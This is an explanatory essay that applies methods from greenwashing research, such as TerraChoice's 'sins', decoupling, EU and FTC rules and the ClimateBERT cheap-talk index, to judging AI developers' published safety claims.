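# Judging AI Safety Claims with the Methods of Greenwashing Research

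## What greenwashing is, and why AI safety claims are compared with it

Greenwashing is communication that makes a firm, product or practice seem better for the environment than it is. The word spread through newspapers and magazines before scholars took it up in the 1990s. Researchers in accounting, marketing, economics and law have since developed ways to recognize, measure and deter greenwashing. AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now publish related claims that their models, practices or plans limit the harm AI could do. Someone reading such a claim is roughly in the position of a shopper holding a bottle marked "eco-friendly". The label may well be true, but the shopper has almost no way to check it.

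### A narrow definition and a broad one

Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, define greenwashing as selective disclosure, in which a company publishes good news about its environmental or social performance and withholds the bad, so that its image is better than its record supports. They needed an exact definition for their mathematical model of what companies choose to disclose. They thought the Concise Oxford English Dictionary was wrong to define greenwash as "disinformation", because disinformation means deliberate falsehood and the companies that activists complain about mostly tell the truth.

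Their example comes from a 2003 list of the year's worst greenwashers. The cruise line Royal Caribbean pointed to its advanced wastewater treatment systems as a sign of environmental progress. It had installed them on 3 of its 26 ships, all of which sailed in Alaska, where state law set the strictest environmental standards in the industry. The claim was accurate, but a passenger would probably picture the whole fleet and mistake legal compliance for a voluntary effort.

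Four years later, Lyon and a different co-author argued in *The Means and End of Greenwash* (Lyon and Montgomery, 2015) that the definition was too narrow because it covers only "hard", verifiable facts. It leaves out vague wording and images, such as the flowers sprouting from a smokestack in a Shell advertisement. They proposed counting as greenwashing any communication that leaves people with overly positive beliefs about an organization's environmental performance, practices or products. They also dropped the requirement of intent, because people can infer too much from even a careful statement.

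The broad definition also includes decoupling, a term from organization theory for a gap between what an organization says and what it does, or between what it does and the result it claims to seek. A company that creates an environmental department but gives it few staff and no influence has decoupled policy from practice. A company has decoupled means from ends if it does what it promised but the promised practice doesn't work. Lyon and Montgomery's example is the adoption of biofuels to slow global warming when it is unclear that they help. They also cite earlier research warning that where cause and effect are hard to trace, outsiders who insist on particular practices may widen the gap between means and ends, because firms will carry out the required practice whether or not it solves the problem.

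How unsettled the word remains is clear from a review by two communication researchers at the University of Mainz. Koch and Denner (2025) collected 332 journal articles and found 646 definitions of greenwashing in them. They then coded what each one contained:

| Element of the definition | Share of 646 definitions |
|---|---|
| Some form of deceptiveness (misleading, false, exaggerated) | 72.4% |
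| A gap between claims and actual practice | 38.9% |
| Selective presentation of positive information | 26.6% |
| Intent to mislead | 11.1% |

The categories overlap, and the sample leaves out regulators, companies and everyone who doesn't write in English-language journals. Still, the core of Lyon and Maxwell's definition appears in only about a quarter of the scholarly definitions. Koch and Denner combine the strands by defining greenwashing as a discrepancy between environmental communication and practice in which false, vague, irrelevant or selective information makes the organization look greener than it is. They specify the direction because some companies do the opposite and say too little about what they do well, which researchers call greenhushing.

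Royal Caribbean's claim counts as greenwashing under both definitions, but an honest overstatement counts only under the broad one. The broad definition is easier for an outsider to apply because words and conduct leave records, while motives mostly don't.

### Why the buyer cannot check

Economists call something a credence good when the buyer cannot verify its quality even after using it. Environmental quality is a standard case. In *Silent Greenwashing* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), Julien Manili, a doctoral student in economics, explains that this leaves wishful thinking unchallenged. A buyer who expects too much of a yogurt's flavor finds out at the first spoonful, but never learns its carbon footprint by eating it.

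Manili found a pot in a French supermarket labelled "Organic yogurt" that didn't say where the milk came from. French shoppers prefer local milk, so a careful shopper reasons that a seller with French milk would have said so. Other shoppers assume the milk is French, which gives sellers of any foreign milk a reason not to state its origin. The careful shopper can therefore tell only that the milk is foreign, not which country it came from, and settles on the most comfortable guess, Spain. If the milk in fact comes from New Zealand, the seller's silence has misled both kinds of shopper.

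This also hurts honest producers. If buyers see little difference between clean and dirty products, they will pay little extra for the clean ones, and in the extreme case only the cheapest quality survives. This is economist George Akerlof's "lemons" problem. Manili's argument is a model, which the yogurt example illustrates but doesn't prove, though Manili also cites an experiment in which mandatory disclosure of genetically modified ingredients nearly doubled the market share of products without them.

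Investors have the same difficulty, and people outside the transaction have a worse one. Lyon and Maxwell argue that greenwash differs from ordinary exaggerated advertising because it involves externalities, which are costs that fall on third parties. A buyer misled about a mattress sleeps badly, but a cruise passenger misled about wastewater can still enjoy the trip while other people bear the harm from the sewage. AI safety claims share this structure. A chatbot can be excellent at writing code but have poor safeguards against helping someone build a weapon, and users who are satisfied with its code would be unlikely to notice.

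### Where AI developers make their claims

Developers make safety claims mainly in safety frameworks, evaluations, system cards and public pledges. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Companies make public pledges jointly or at the invitation of governments.

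Companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. Sixteen companies promised to write one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By 2025, twelve had done so. As of December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

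Frameworks also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023 onward, five of them from 2026. Anyone checking whether the company kept a promise first has to establish which version was in force.

The vocabulary of greenwashing research fits these documents fairly well. A system card that included the reassuring evaluations and left out the worrying ones would be selective disclosure. A framework that staff ignored under deadline pressure would be decoupling of policy from practice. If a company followed its framework fully but the safeguards didn't stop a determined attacker, that would be decoupling of means from ends. It is harder to tell these cases from honest conduct than to name them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of the twelve published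 frameworks, found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already used would have scored 54%, three times the median.

### Safetywashing, AI washing and ethics washing

Safetywashing is communication that makes an AI developer or its work seem to do more for safety than it does. Scholl (2022) proposed the word, by analogy with greenwashing, in *Safetywashing*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. The post opens with a small butterfly preserve owned by the oil company Chevron, which, by Scholl's account, spent far more on advertising the preserve than on maintaining it. The next example is a start-up that was training AI models to operate other software and described its work as the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project did more harm than good to safety, but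 admitted to knowing nothing about the company beyond its website.

The word was probably already in use, since a commenter under *Safetywashing* remembered hearing it often while working on AI ethics in 2018. In January 2023 a longer forum post, written independently, widened the meaning to cover a company's priorities as well as its products. One of its examples was a safety team that features in the company's publicity but has little power inside the company, which is an example of decoupling. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) then applied the word to benchmarks, the standardized tests researchers use to compare models. In their paper, also titled *Safetywashing*, they asked whether the benchmarks labelled "safety" measure progress in safety at all.

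*AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) defines AI washing as exaggerating, misrepresenting or falsely claiming AI capabilities for reputational or financial advantage, as when a firm relabels a simple rule-based program "AI-powered". An AI washer typically overstates how powerful its technology is, whereas a developer that misleads about safety may understate what its model could do if misused. The two practices overlap in one category of Elsayed's typology, "governance and ethical AI washing", where a company announces principles for responsible AI but never builds the means to enforce them.

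That corner is close to what others call ethics washing, the use of ethics as what Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, call "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". They counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website. In 2024 "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times and "ethics" 7 times. These counts don't show whether any of the 687 uses was misleading, but they suggest examining safety claims, because OpenAI, at least, makes its public assurances in the language of safety.

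### Four shared gaps

Dhanorkar (2026), in *Allbirds’ 600% stock surge*, makes the fullest case for using greenwashing to understand AI washing. Dhanorkar studies corporate sustainability at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Allbirds is a shoe company whose share price rose sevenfold after it announced a vague shift to AI. Dhanorkar counts glossing over risks as AI washing, so much of the argument also applies to safety claims. Dhanorkar identifies four gaps.

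The first gap is the lack of common standards. More than 200 sets of AI principles and guidelines existed by 2023, and a company can choose whichever suits it. Sustainability reporting was in a similar state in the early 2000s, until bodies such as the Global Reporting Initiative set common metrics. The materiality gap concerns which effects are important enough that a company must disclose them. No comprehensive US framework requires companies to assess this for AI, so developers largely decide for themselves. On verification, Dhanorkar observes that one AI auditor may run extensive tests while another simply relies on the company's documents.

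The last gap is enforcement. Suppose a misleading claim brings a company a gain *G*, the chance of detection is *p*, and the penalty is *F*. The company can expect to profit from the claim whenever *G* > *pF*. Dhanorkar judges that in AI the gain far exceeds the expected penalty, and cites Volkswagen, which paid over $30 billion after regulators found it cheating on emissions tests, as an example of enforcement that changes behavior.

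The parallel is persuasive on standards and verification, but the examples of enforcement are weaker than they look. Volkswagen's case depended on a physical test that regulators could run themselves. Dhanorkar's other example is BP's penalties for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which were for the disaster rather than for a claim. Greenwashing also continued after some of the gaps were closed. Lyon and Montgomery predicted in 2015 that greenwashing would end. According to the Erb Institute's *Are companies’ ESG and net zero commitments a form of greenwashing?*, the two later concluded with Julian Barg that it had grown and moved into promises about the future, which nobody can yet check. Safety frameworks consist largely of such promises.

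### Four questions for any method

Whether a method from greenwashing research will work on AI safety claims depends on the inputs it needs, and a reader can identify most of these by asking four questions.

The plainest difference between AI safety claims and environmental claims is that catastrophic risk has no agreed physical unit. Carbon dioxide is measured in tonnes, a laboratory can sample wastewater, and anyone with a fleet list can count the fleet. AI evaluations produce scores, but there is no accepted way to turn a score into a probability of disaster, and Ren and colleagues describe the whole field of AI safety as "poorly defined and inconsistently measured".

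Elsayed argues that auditors and certifiers can verify environmental claims from outside, whereas checking a claim about AI takes technical expertise and access to internal systems. Elsayed also considers environmental claims hard to verify, so the difference is one of degree. Outsiders can test a released model through its public interface, but they can't examine an unreleased model or the company's internal security unless the developer gives them access.

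Many findings about greenwashing come from statistical analysis of large samples. Lyon and Montgomery cite a 2009 count in which over three-quarters of the S&P 500, or at least 375 firms, had web pages on their social and environmental performance. Researchers can't do the same kind of analysis with twelve AI safety frameworks that are all worded differently.

False claims in AI marketing can be penalized, to a point. Debevoise's *AI Washing* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the US Federal Trade Commission holds AI marketing claims to the usual advertising standard, so they must be truthful, not misleading, and backed by evidence. False claims about catastrophic risk are harder to penalize because of *p* in Dhanorkar's arithmetic, the chance of being caught. An inspector can find pollution in the river when a factory lies about its discharge, but a developer that overstates its protection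 against a rare catastrophe may leave no visible harm for years, and by the time harm appears, a fine may come too late to matter.

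## Sorting a claim by the way it could mislead

False claims, vague claims and true but one-sided claims need different checks. A reader can check a false claim against the facts and a vague one against a definition, but to check a one-sided claim, the reader has to find out what the company left out. Researchers have drawn up several typologies of such claims. The best known comes from *The Six Sins of Greenwashing* (2007), a survey of products in stores by the environmental marketing firm TerraChoice.

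### Seven "sins"

In spring 2007 TerraChoice sent researchers into six large stores to record every environmental claim they saw. They found 1,753 claims on 1,018 products. The firm compared the claims with guidance from bodies such as the US Federal Trade Commission and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), then sorted the failures into six patterns, which it called sins. Its larger 2009 survey, *The Seven Sins of Greenwashing*, added a seventh, false labels.

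| Sin | Question to ask | Example | Claims in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trade-off | Does the claim cover only a narrow set of issues? | Paper sold on its recycled content, with no mention of emissions from making it | 57% |
| No proof | Does the claim lead the reader to evidence? | Lamps called energy-efficient without any support | 26% |
| Vagueness | Is the meaning specific and clear? | "All natural" (arsenic is natural) | 11% |
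| Irrelevance | Could every competing product claim the same? | "CFC-free", decades after the law banned these ozone-destroying chemicals | 4% |
| Lesser of two evils | Is the whole product category of doubtful benefit? | Organic cigarettes | 1% |
| Fibbing | Is the claim true? | A plastic detergent container marked "100% recycled paper" | Under 1% |
| False label | Does the seal come from an independent body? | Aluminum foil with a seal for the maker's own environmental program | Added in 2009 |

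The percentages are shares of claims, not of products. A news article, *New Study Finds Misleading Green Claims in 99 Percent of Products Surveyed*, puts the number of hidden trade-offs at 998. This number and TerraChoice's counts for the other five sins add up to exactly 1,753, the total number of claims, so the firm seems to have assigned one sin to every claim. But it also reported that one product passed, and that product's claims should have had no sin. This tiny discrepancy suggests that the counting was less exact than it looks.

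In 2009 the firm recorded 2,219 products in the United States and Canada. All but 25 had at least one sin.

### When almost everything fails

Scot Case, the firm's vice president, told Trellis in the interview *Renouncing the Six Sins of Greenwashing* that the 2007 result made the team panic that they were being too strict. They kept the test because people had been discussing green marketing for 20 years and plenty of studies had set out what information consumers needed. Case also stressed that they were judging the claims, not how green the products were.

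That may justify the test as a standard for marketers, but it is a poor way to tell good claims from bad ones. If half of the 2,219 products carried honest claims, including all 25 clean products, learning that a product had failed would raise the chance that its claims were misleading only from 50% to 50.6%. If nearly all the claims were misleading, the 98% figure would be accurate, but a shopper comparing two products would still learn almost nothing from it.

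The overall figure also gives very different faults equal weight. A tissue box that gives no source for its recycled content fails, and so does a shampoo that falsely claims organic certification. The individual categories are much more informative. In 2007 hidden trade-offs were about a hundred times as common as outright falsehoods, which suggests that someone checking green claims should spend more time looking for omissions than for lies.

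The number of claims counted in each category depends on who applies the categories and how. According to TerraChoice's *The Sins of Greenwashing* (2010), the share of products with a hidden trade-off fell from 71.3% in 2009 to 27.4% in 2010. The firm attributed at least part of the fall to a change in how it defined and applied the category. A reader who saw only these figures would conclude that companies had become far more candid in a year.

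For the 2010 survey two analysts judged each product independently, and the project lead settled disagreements. TerraChoice published no figure for how often the analysts agreed. A raw percentage would have needed correcting anyway, because two people who fail almost everything will agree most of the time by luck. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In 2010, 95.6% of products failed, so two analysts who each failed that share at random would agree 91.6% of the time. Even if the real analysts had agreed on 95% of products, kappa would have been only about 0.4.

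Later researchers have tried to make such judgments more reliable. *Testing the greenwashing assessment framework* reports the first empirical test of one scheme for assessing statements by companies and governments, and its findings led to a proposed revision. *Green claims and grey areas* (2026) offers regulators and investors a diagnostic tool, which it describes as rigorously validated.

TerraChoice also had a commercial interest in the results. It advised companies on green marketing, and in its reports it told shoppers to look for independent eco-labels. By 2010 it had joined UL, a testing company that sells environmental certification. That year TerraChoice found that more than 30% of products with labels meeting a strict ISO standard were free of sins, against 4.4% overall. Part of that difference comes from the definitions. TerraChoice counted certification as proof, so it was less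 likely to find the sin of no proof in a certified product, and it found that sin in 70.1% of all products. The firm's interest doesn't make its counts wrong, but it is a good reason to want counts from an independent source.

### Beyond the product label

The sins were designed for packages. Lyon and Montgomery reviewed research on whole organizations and identified seven varieties of greenwash:

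- selective disclosure
- empty claims and policies
- dubious certifications and labels
- endorsements from co-opted campaign groups
- ineffective voluntary programs
- misleading narrative
- misleading imagery

Some ways of misleading correspond closely to the sins of greenwashing. A hidden trade-off is selective disclosure about a product, as when an advertisement praises hand dryers for saving the trees that would have become paper towels. Other ways of misleading can only be judged with evidence that isn't on the package. For example, the Canadian environmental group Pollution Probe endorsed a grocery chain's "green" product line, and faced dissent from its own members and criticism from Greenpeace. Judging such an endorsement requires looking at the relationship between the group and the chain as well as the wording.

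Lyon and Montgomery cite a study of Climate Leaders, a voluntary program of the US Environmental Protection Agency, in which early members reduced their carbon footprints more than non-members did, but late joiners did not. Both groups could truthfully advertise their membership. Likewise, an AI developer's signature on the Seoul commitments doesn't by itself show what the company changed.

Lyon and Montgomery acknowledge that the varieties overlap, and they don't consider the list complete. Mazda used both misleading imagery and something close to a false label when it advertised its engine technology with the Lorax, a children's-book character who speaks for the trees, and a "Certified Truffula Tree Seal of Approval". *Greenwashing Terms, Explained*, a guide that draws on the same researchers' work, adds "political spin", in which a company boasts of green commitments while lobbying against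 environmental laws. The boast could be true, so a reader could find the problem only by checking the company's lobbying record.

Coarser schemes reduce the overlap but lose detail. *The influence of greenwashing practices on brand attitude* (2024) sorts claims by whether they involve false, vague or hidden information. Fibbing and false labels both count as "false", but a precise claim with no evidence behind it does not clearly fit any category. Accountancy Europe's *Types of greenwashing* (2026) sorts by the claimant's state of mind, from negligence through recklessness to fraud. That matters when deciding on a punishment, but an outsider reading a claim rarely has the evidence to apply it.

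The overlap does little harm in practice. If a claim might be both vague and unproven, the reader can ask for a definition and for evidence. The overlap becomes a problem when someone compares companies by their number of sins, because the count depends on whether the coder recorded one sin or two for such a claim.

### Policy and practice, means and ends

The two kinds of decoupling require different evidence to detect. Suppose a developer promises to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons before releasing it. If the developer skips the test, its practice has departed from its policy, and checking for a dated test record would show this. If it runs the test but the questions are too easy to reveal a dangerous model, it has kept its promise but failed to reduce the risk. The test record would not expose this failure, so a reviewer would also need evidence that the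 test can identify dangerous models.

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argues that researchers had focused too much on the gap between policy and practice. Growing demands for accountability and transparency push organizations to do what their policies promise. Lyon and Montgomery draw on this argument to suggest that, as the gap between policy and practice narrows, a gap between means and ends may be replacing it.

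Strict enforcement can even widen that gap, because detailed rules leave companies less room to adapt when a required practice turns out not to work. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran every test on a list, but stricter auditing won't make the results informative if the tests were badly chosen.

Checking compliance is still worthwhile, because a safeguard that a company never installed can't protect anyone, and a broken promise is usually easier to prove than an ineffective safeguard. But evidence that a company installed a safeguard doesn't show that the safeguard works. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) urges researchers to move from asking whether companies carry out their social responsibility programs to asking how those programs affect society and the environment.

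### From labels to promises

Montgomery, Lyon and Barg (2023), in *No End in Sight?*, divide greenwash research into three phases: static communication, dynamic management and narratives about the future. The sins fit the first phase well because they treat a claim as fixed words or pictures on a package. Decoupling fits the second because it concerns how a company manages the relation between its image and its operations.

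The third phase includes what these researchers call futurewashing. *Greenwashing Terms, Explained* defines it as making vague promises about future performance without evidence, such as a distant net-zero pledge with no scientific basis. In the Erb Institute's *Greenwashing 3.0*, Montgomery describes companies making misleading claims about their climate strategies to impress investors, who increasingly treat climate risk as a financial risk.

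The category of fibbing doesn't help much with such promises, but vagueness and lack of proof still apply. A reader can ask exactly what the company has promised and whether it has published a plan that would fulfill the promise.

### AI safety claims by category

The table pairs each category with a statement from an AI developer. Including a statement means only that it is reasonable to ask whether it misleads in that way, and two of the statements pass that check.

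| Category | Published statement | Fact that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden trade-off | OpenAI on GPT-4, 2023: "82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content" than GPT-3.5 | Whether GPT-4 was more dangerous in other ways, and whether OpenAI disclosed that |
| Hidden trade-off | Meta on Llama 2, 2023: "Testing conducted to date has been in English" | **Passes.** Meta itself names an important gap in the testing |
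| No proof | Safe Superintelligence, 2024: safety is "insulated from short-term commercial pressures" | The terms agreed with investors, and who can overrule a safety decision |
| Vagueness | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2024: measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels" | A stated level of acceptable risk and a way to measure it |
| Irrelevance | Google on Gemini, 2023: "the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google AI model to date" | Whether the additional tests covered the most serious risks, or merely outnumbered earlier ones |
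| Lesser of two evils | Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, 2024: "open source AI will be safer than the alternatives" | The absolute risk from powerful models of either kind |
| Fibbing | OpenAI, 2023: "We spent 6 months making GPT-4 safer and more aligned" | Dated records of the work |
| False label | Anthropic, 2024: "joint pre-deployment testing of the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet model" by US and UK government institutes | **Passes.** The institutes published their own report on the tests |
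| Policy and practice | OpenAI, 2023: a pledge to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to controlling superintelligent AI | Records of the computing power that the safety team received |
| Means and ends | Anthropic, 2025: "We have activated the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Deployment and Security Standards" | How often determined attackers get past these protections |
| Promise about the future | Safe Superintelligence, 2024: "making sure our safety always remains ahead" of capabilities | A definition of "ahead", with a point at which the company would stop |

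OpenAI's claim about disallowed content gives a number and a named comparison, so it is not vague. However, the number came from internal evaluations, so the claim may lack adequate proof. OpenAI also published a system card describing other risks of GPT-4, which is evidence against a hidden trade-off, but a reader who saw only the percentage on the product page could still have formed too favorable an impression.

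Whether Anthropic's phrase about acceptable risk is vague depends on how much of the surrounding document the reader considers. In 2009 TerraChoice accepted a vague label if the product's website explained it. Anthropic's policy gives the phrase some content by describing dangerous capabilities and the protections they require. However, the policy sets no numerical level of risk, so an outsider could check whether the company had installed the protections but not whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

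The "lesser of two evils" category works badly for AI. TerraChoice could call organic cigarettes a distraction because few people dispute that smoking is harmful, but people disagree about whether building ever more capable AI is. Someone who thinks companies should stop would put almost every safety claim in this category, while someone who expects large benefits would put very few there. Readers would therefore be judging the industry before they had examined the claim.

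The two passing statements are modest. Meta admitted a limit on its testing, and Anthropic reported that outside bodies had carried out tests. Neither statement establishes that the model was safe, and government testing does not imply official approval. Most of the unsettled statements are stronger, and the facts needed to settle several of them are in contracts, work records and computing logs that only the developer can access.

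## Testing the wording: vague terms, missing proof and promises about the future

Readers can check the wording of a developer's safety claims without seeing its contracts or computing logs, so this is probably the easiest method from greenwashing research to try on AI. Regulators have written rules for checking environmental claims this way, and researchers have since tried to automate part of the work.

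### Evidence for every reasonable reading

The FTC's *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2012), usually called the Green Guides, explain how the agency applies the US ban on deceptive advertising to environmental claims. The Guides are not binding, so to act against a company, the FTC has to prove that the claim was deceptive. The 2012 text was current as of July 2026.

Under the Guides, the FTC judges a claim by the impression it leaves on reasonable consumers. Before making a claim, a company needs evidence for every reasonable interpretation of it. The FTC therefore advises against unqualified terms such as "eco-friendly". Some buyers will take the term to mean that the product has far-reaching benefits and others that it does no harm at all, and hardly any company could prove both.

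A company can make the term acceptable by narrowing it. "Eco-friendly: made with recycled materials" is acceptable if the explanation is prominent, the whole product apart from minor parts is recycled, the recycled material makes the product better for the environment overall, and nothing else in the advertisement misleads. An advertisement can also deceive through its pictures. One of the FTC's examples shows a laser printer in a bird's nest and makes no environmental claim in words.

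A claim that includes a number can still mislead. The FTC describes a rug labelled "50% more recycled content than before", whose maker had raised the recycled share from 2% to 3%. The label is true, but most shoppers would imagine a much bigger change. Likewise, OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content could describe a fall in the response rate from 50% to 9%, or from 1% to 0.18%. Readers need the starting rate to know which.

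The word "safe" is at least as ambiguous as "eco-friendly". One customer may take it to mean that a chatbot won't upset a child, another that it won't help someone make a weapon, and a third that thieves can't steal the model. By the FTC's reasoning, a developer that calls its model safe without qualification would need evidence for all three meanings.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority published its Green Claims Code in 2021 as guidance on existing consumer law. Its six principles require claims to be truthful and accurate, be clear and unambiguous, not hide important information, make only fair comparisons, consider the product's full life cycle, and be backed by evidence. The life-cycle principle would be demanding for AI developers, because a claim about a released chatbot usually doesn't cover the months when the company was training the model and using it internally.

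### What the EU bans

A 2020 European Commission study examined 150 environmental claims and judged 80 of them (53.3%) vague, misleading or unfounded, and 40% unsubstantiated. The 53.3% figure combines three faults, so it doesn't show how many claims were false. *Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025), a survey of automated methods, cites comparable results from Australia's consumer regulator, which found misleading claims at 57% of 247 businesses, and from an international network of regulators, which found them on 40% of about 500 websites. These rates are far below TerraChoice's 98%, though the samples differ.

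*Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024), the Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition Directive, amends the European Union's general law on unfair commercial practices. Member states have had to apply it since 27 September 2026. It covers voluntary claims in text, pictures, labels and brand names. Clancy (2026) explains in *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law* that the directive applies mainly to what companies tell consumers, although Belgium and Germany also scrutinize claims made to other businesses.

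| Type of claim | Rule | How authorities apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, such as "green" or "climate friendly" | Banned unless the company can demonstrate officially recognized excellent performance relevant to the claim | In all cases |
| About a whole product or business | Banned if it holds for only one part or activity | In all cases |
| Neutral, reduced or positive climate impact through offsets | Banned for products | In all cases |
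| Sustainability label | Banned unless a public authority established it or it rests on a qualifying certification scheme | In all cases |
| Future environmental performance | Misleading without public commitments, a realistic plan and independent checks | Case by case |

Under the EU's test, a claim is not generic if the company explains it clearly in the same place. "Climate-friendly packaging" is generic, but a statement that all the energy used to make the packaging was renewable is specific. TerraChoice's 2009 test was less strict because it accepted an explanation on the product's website. A developer that called its model "safe" in an advertisement and explained the word only in a long system card would pass TerraChoice's test but fail the EU's.

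Otherwise the company has to point to something like the EU Ecolabel or the top class on an official energy label. Even that doesn't justify words such as "sustainable" or "responsible", because they also imply good social performance. AI developers often use "responsible" too, as in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but AI safety has no established equivalent of the Ecolabel.

The rule on offsets covers phrases such as "climate neutral" and "CO2 neutral certified". A company can use them only if they describe the product's actual impact over its life cycle. It may still advertise its spending on carbon credits if the advertisement isn't misleading. The ban applies even when the credits produce the promised reductions, because reductions elsewhere don't change the product's own emissions.

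A labelling scheme must be open to any company that meets its requirements, consult experts, and have a way to withdraw the label from companies that break the rules. A body independent of both the scheme's owner and the company must monitor compliance. A developer's own safety badge would not meet these conditions, however strict the developer's internal rules.

The rule on promises is the most relevant to AI. A company that advertises future environmental performance must make clear, objective, public and verifiable commitments. It must set them out in a detailed plan with measurable targets, deadlines and resources. An independent expert must check progress regularly, with findings available to consumers.

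OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power for controlling superintelligent AI would have met part of this standard, because it specified an amount and a four-year period. But it did not provide for an outside expert to check whether the safety team was receiving its share, so readers had no regular way to follow progress.

These new rules apply only to environmental claims, but the general law that the directive amends also prohibits misleading consumers about a product's risks and test results. That could cover some AI safety claims, particularly if a chatbot advertisement makes a false statement about test results.

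### The missing half

The Commission proposed the Green Claims Directive in March 2023. It would have required companies to support specific environmental claims with scientific evidence and have an independent verifier approve them before publication. A draft from the Council of the European Union describes the proposal as a complement to Directive 2024/825.

In June 2025, just before the final talks were due, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal. It objected that the law would burden some 30 million very small businesses. The Council's presidency then called off the talks. By April 2026, C2C Certified's *Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition* (2026), a certifier's guide for companies, described the proposal as "now withdrawn".

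Gros (2026) wrote in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that "only half" of the two-part system survived. European companies may no longer make unfounded claims, but they have no clear way to prove that a claim is true.

That criticism is a little too broad, because the surviving directive requires independent checks for labels and promises, though not for specific claims about the present. A company can avoid the ban on generic claims by replacing "climate-friendly packaging" with a figure for renewable energy. The general law still forbids it to lie, but nobody has to approve the figure in advance, and the EU has no common procedure for proving it. So the directive encourages companies to make more specific claims, but the law that would have set out how to check them is gone.

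If a developer replaced "safe" with a test score, its readers would be in much the same position, because there would be no agreed method for producing the score.

### Measuring cheap talk

Large companies publish far more text than anyone could check by hand. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, therefore automated the test for vagueness. Their tool, ClimateBERT, is a language model that they trained on about two million paragraphs of climate-related news, research abstracts and company reports. They then trained versions of it to sort paragraphs from annual reports in three steps:

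1. Find the paragraphs about climate.
2. Mark a paragraph as a commitment if it contains a target for the future or an action the company has already taken.
3. Mark each commitment as specific if it gives clear, tangible details particular to the company, and as non-specific if it doesn't.

The cheap talk index is the share of commitments that are non-specific:

CTI = non-specific commitment paragraphs / all commitment paragraphs

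A report with 20 commitment paragraphs, 13 of them non-specific, would score 0.65. The method works on whole paragraphs. ClimateBERT's *Model Card for distilroberta-base-climate-specificity* warns that the model may do poorly on single sentences, so the method would be a bad way to judge an isolated slogan.

Bingler and colleagues applied the index to 14,584 annual reports from 1,543 large companies. Between 2010 and 2020, climate commitments rose by nearly 20%, while non-specific commitments rose by almost 80% relative to specific ones. Among financial companies, commitments rose by more than 150% and cheap talk by more than 60%.

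Companies involved with climate initiatives weren't consistently more specific. According to slides that Bingler and colleagues made for a working version of the study, companies that publicly supported a set of voluntary disclosure recommendations scored about 0.04 higher on the index than otherwise similar companies, which amounts to one more vague paragraph in every 25 commitments. Companies that investors had targeted through the campaign Climate Action 100+ scored about 0.04 lower. Both differences are small, and they are correlations, so they don't show that the initiatives caused them.

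The slides also compare the index with emissions. They found no statistically significant relationship over the whole decade, but from 2017 to 2020, companies with more cheap talk increased their total emissions faster. This is some evidence that vague wording can accompany poor conduct, but the relationship is too unstable to be used to judge any one company. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) uses the same classifiers with different indicators and looks for mismatches between a company's tone, its stated commitments and its measured performance.

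### How good is the answer key?

Specificity classifiers are trained on examples that people have labelled, and those labels are unreliable. Experts labelled 1,000 paragraphs for training and 320 for testing, according to the *Dataset Card for climate_specificity*. Calamai and colleagues report that agreement between the labellers was only 0.17 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

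The classifier's own score was 77%, close to that of much simpler methods. This score is an F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged paragraphs that deserved it) with recall *R* (the share of deserving paragraphs that the program flagged):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

An F1 of 77% means that the program matches the human labels fairly well, but the people who made those labels often disagreed, so the score doesn't establish that the program's judgments are correct. The index may still be useful for comparing averages across thousands of reports, where some errors cancel out, but a small difference between two companies could easily be noise.

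Rare problems are harder to detect. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 paragraphs are misleading, and a program catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. It will flag 45 misleading paragraphs and 95 others, so about two-thirds of its flags will be wrong. Calamai and colleagues calculate that a program with an F1 of 90% on a balanced test would score only 47% under these conditions. Most of the studies they reviewed used fairly balanced tests.

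They also found that researchers mostly look for signs such as vagueness or a very positive tone, rather than greenwashing itself, because there is no large collection of verified cases. One method that scored tweets by their linguistic features gave a high greenwashing score to a company's invitation to read a web page.

Newer detectors use larger language models and look for evidence. *EmeraldMind* (Kaoukis, Koufopoulos and colleagues, 2025) searches companies' sustainability reports for facts relevant to a claim, then labels the claim as greenwashing or not, or abstains. The researchers could find only one public set of verified cases, and 51 of its 91 claims were usable. The best version of the system judged 39 of those 51 claims and got 36 right, which is 92% of the claims it judged but 71% of all 51.

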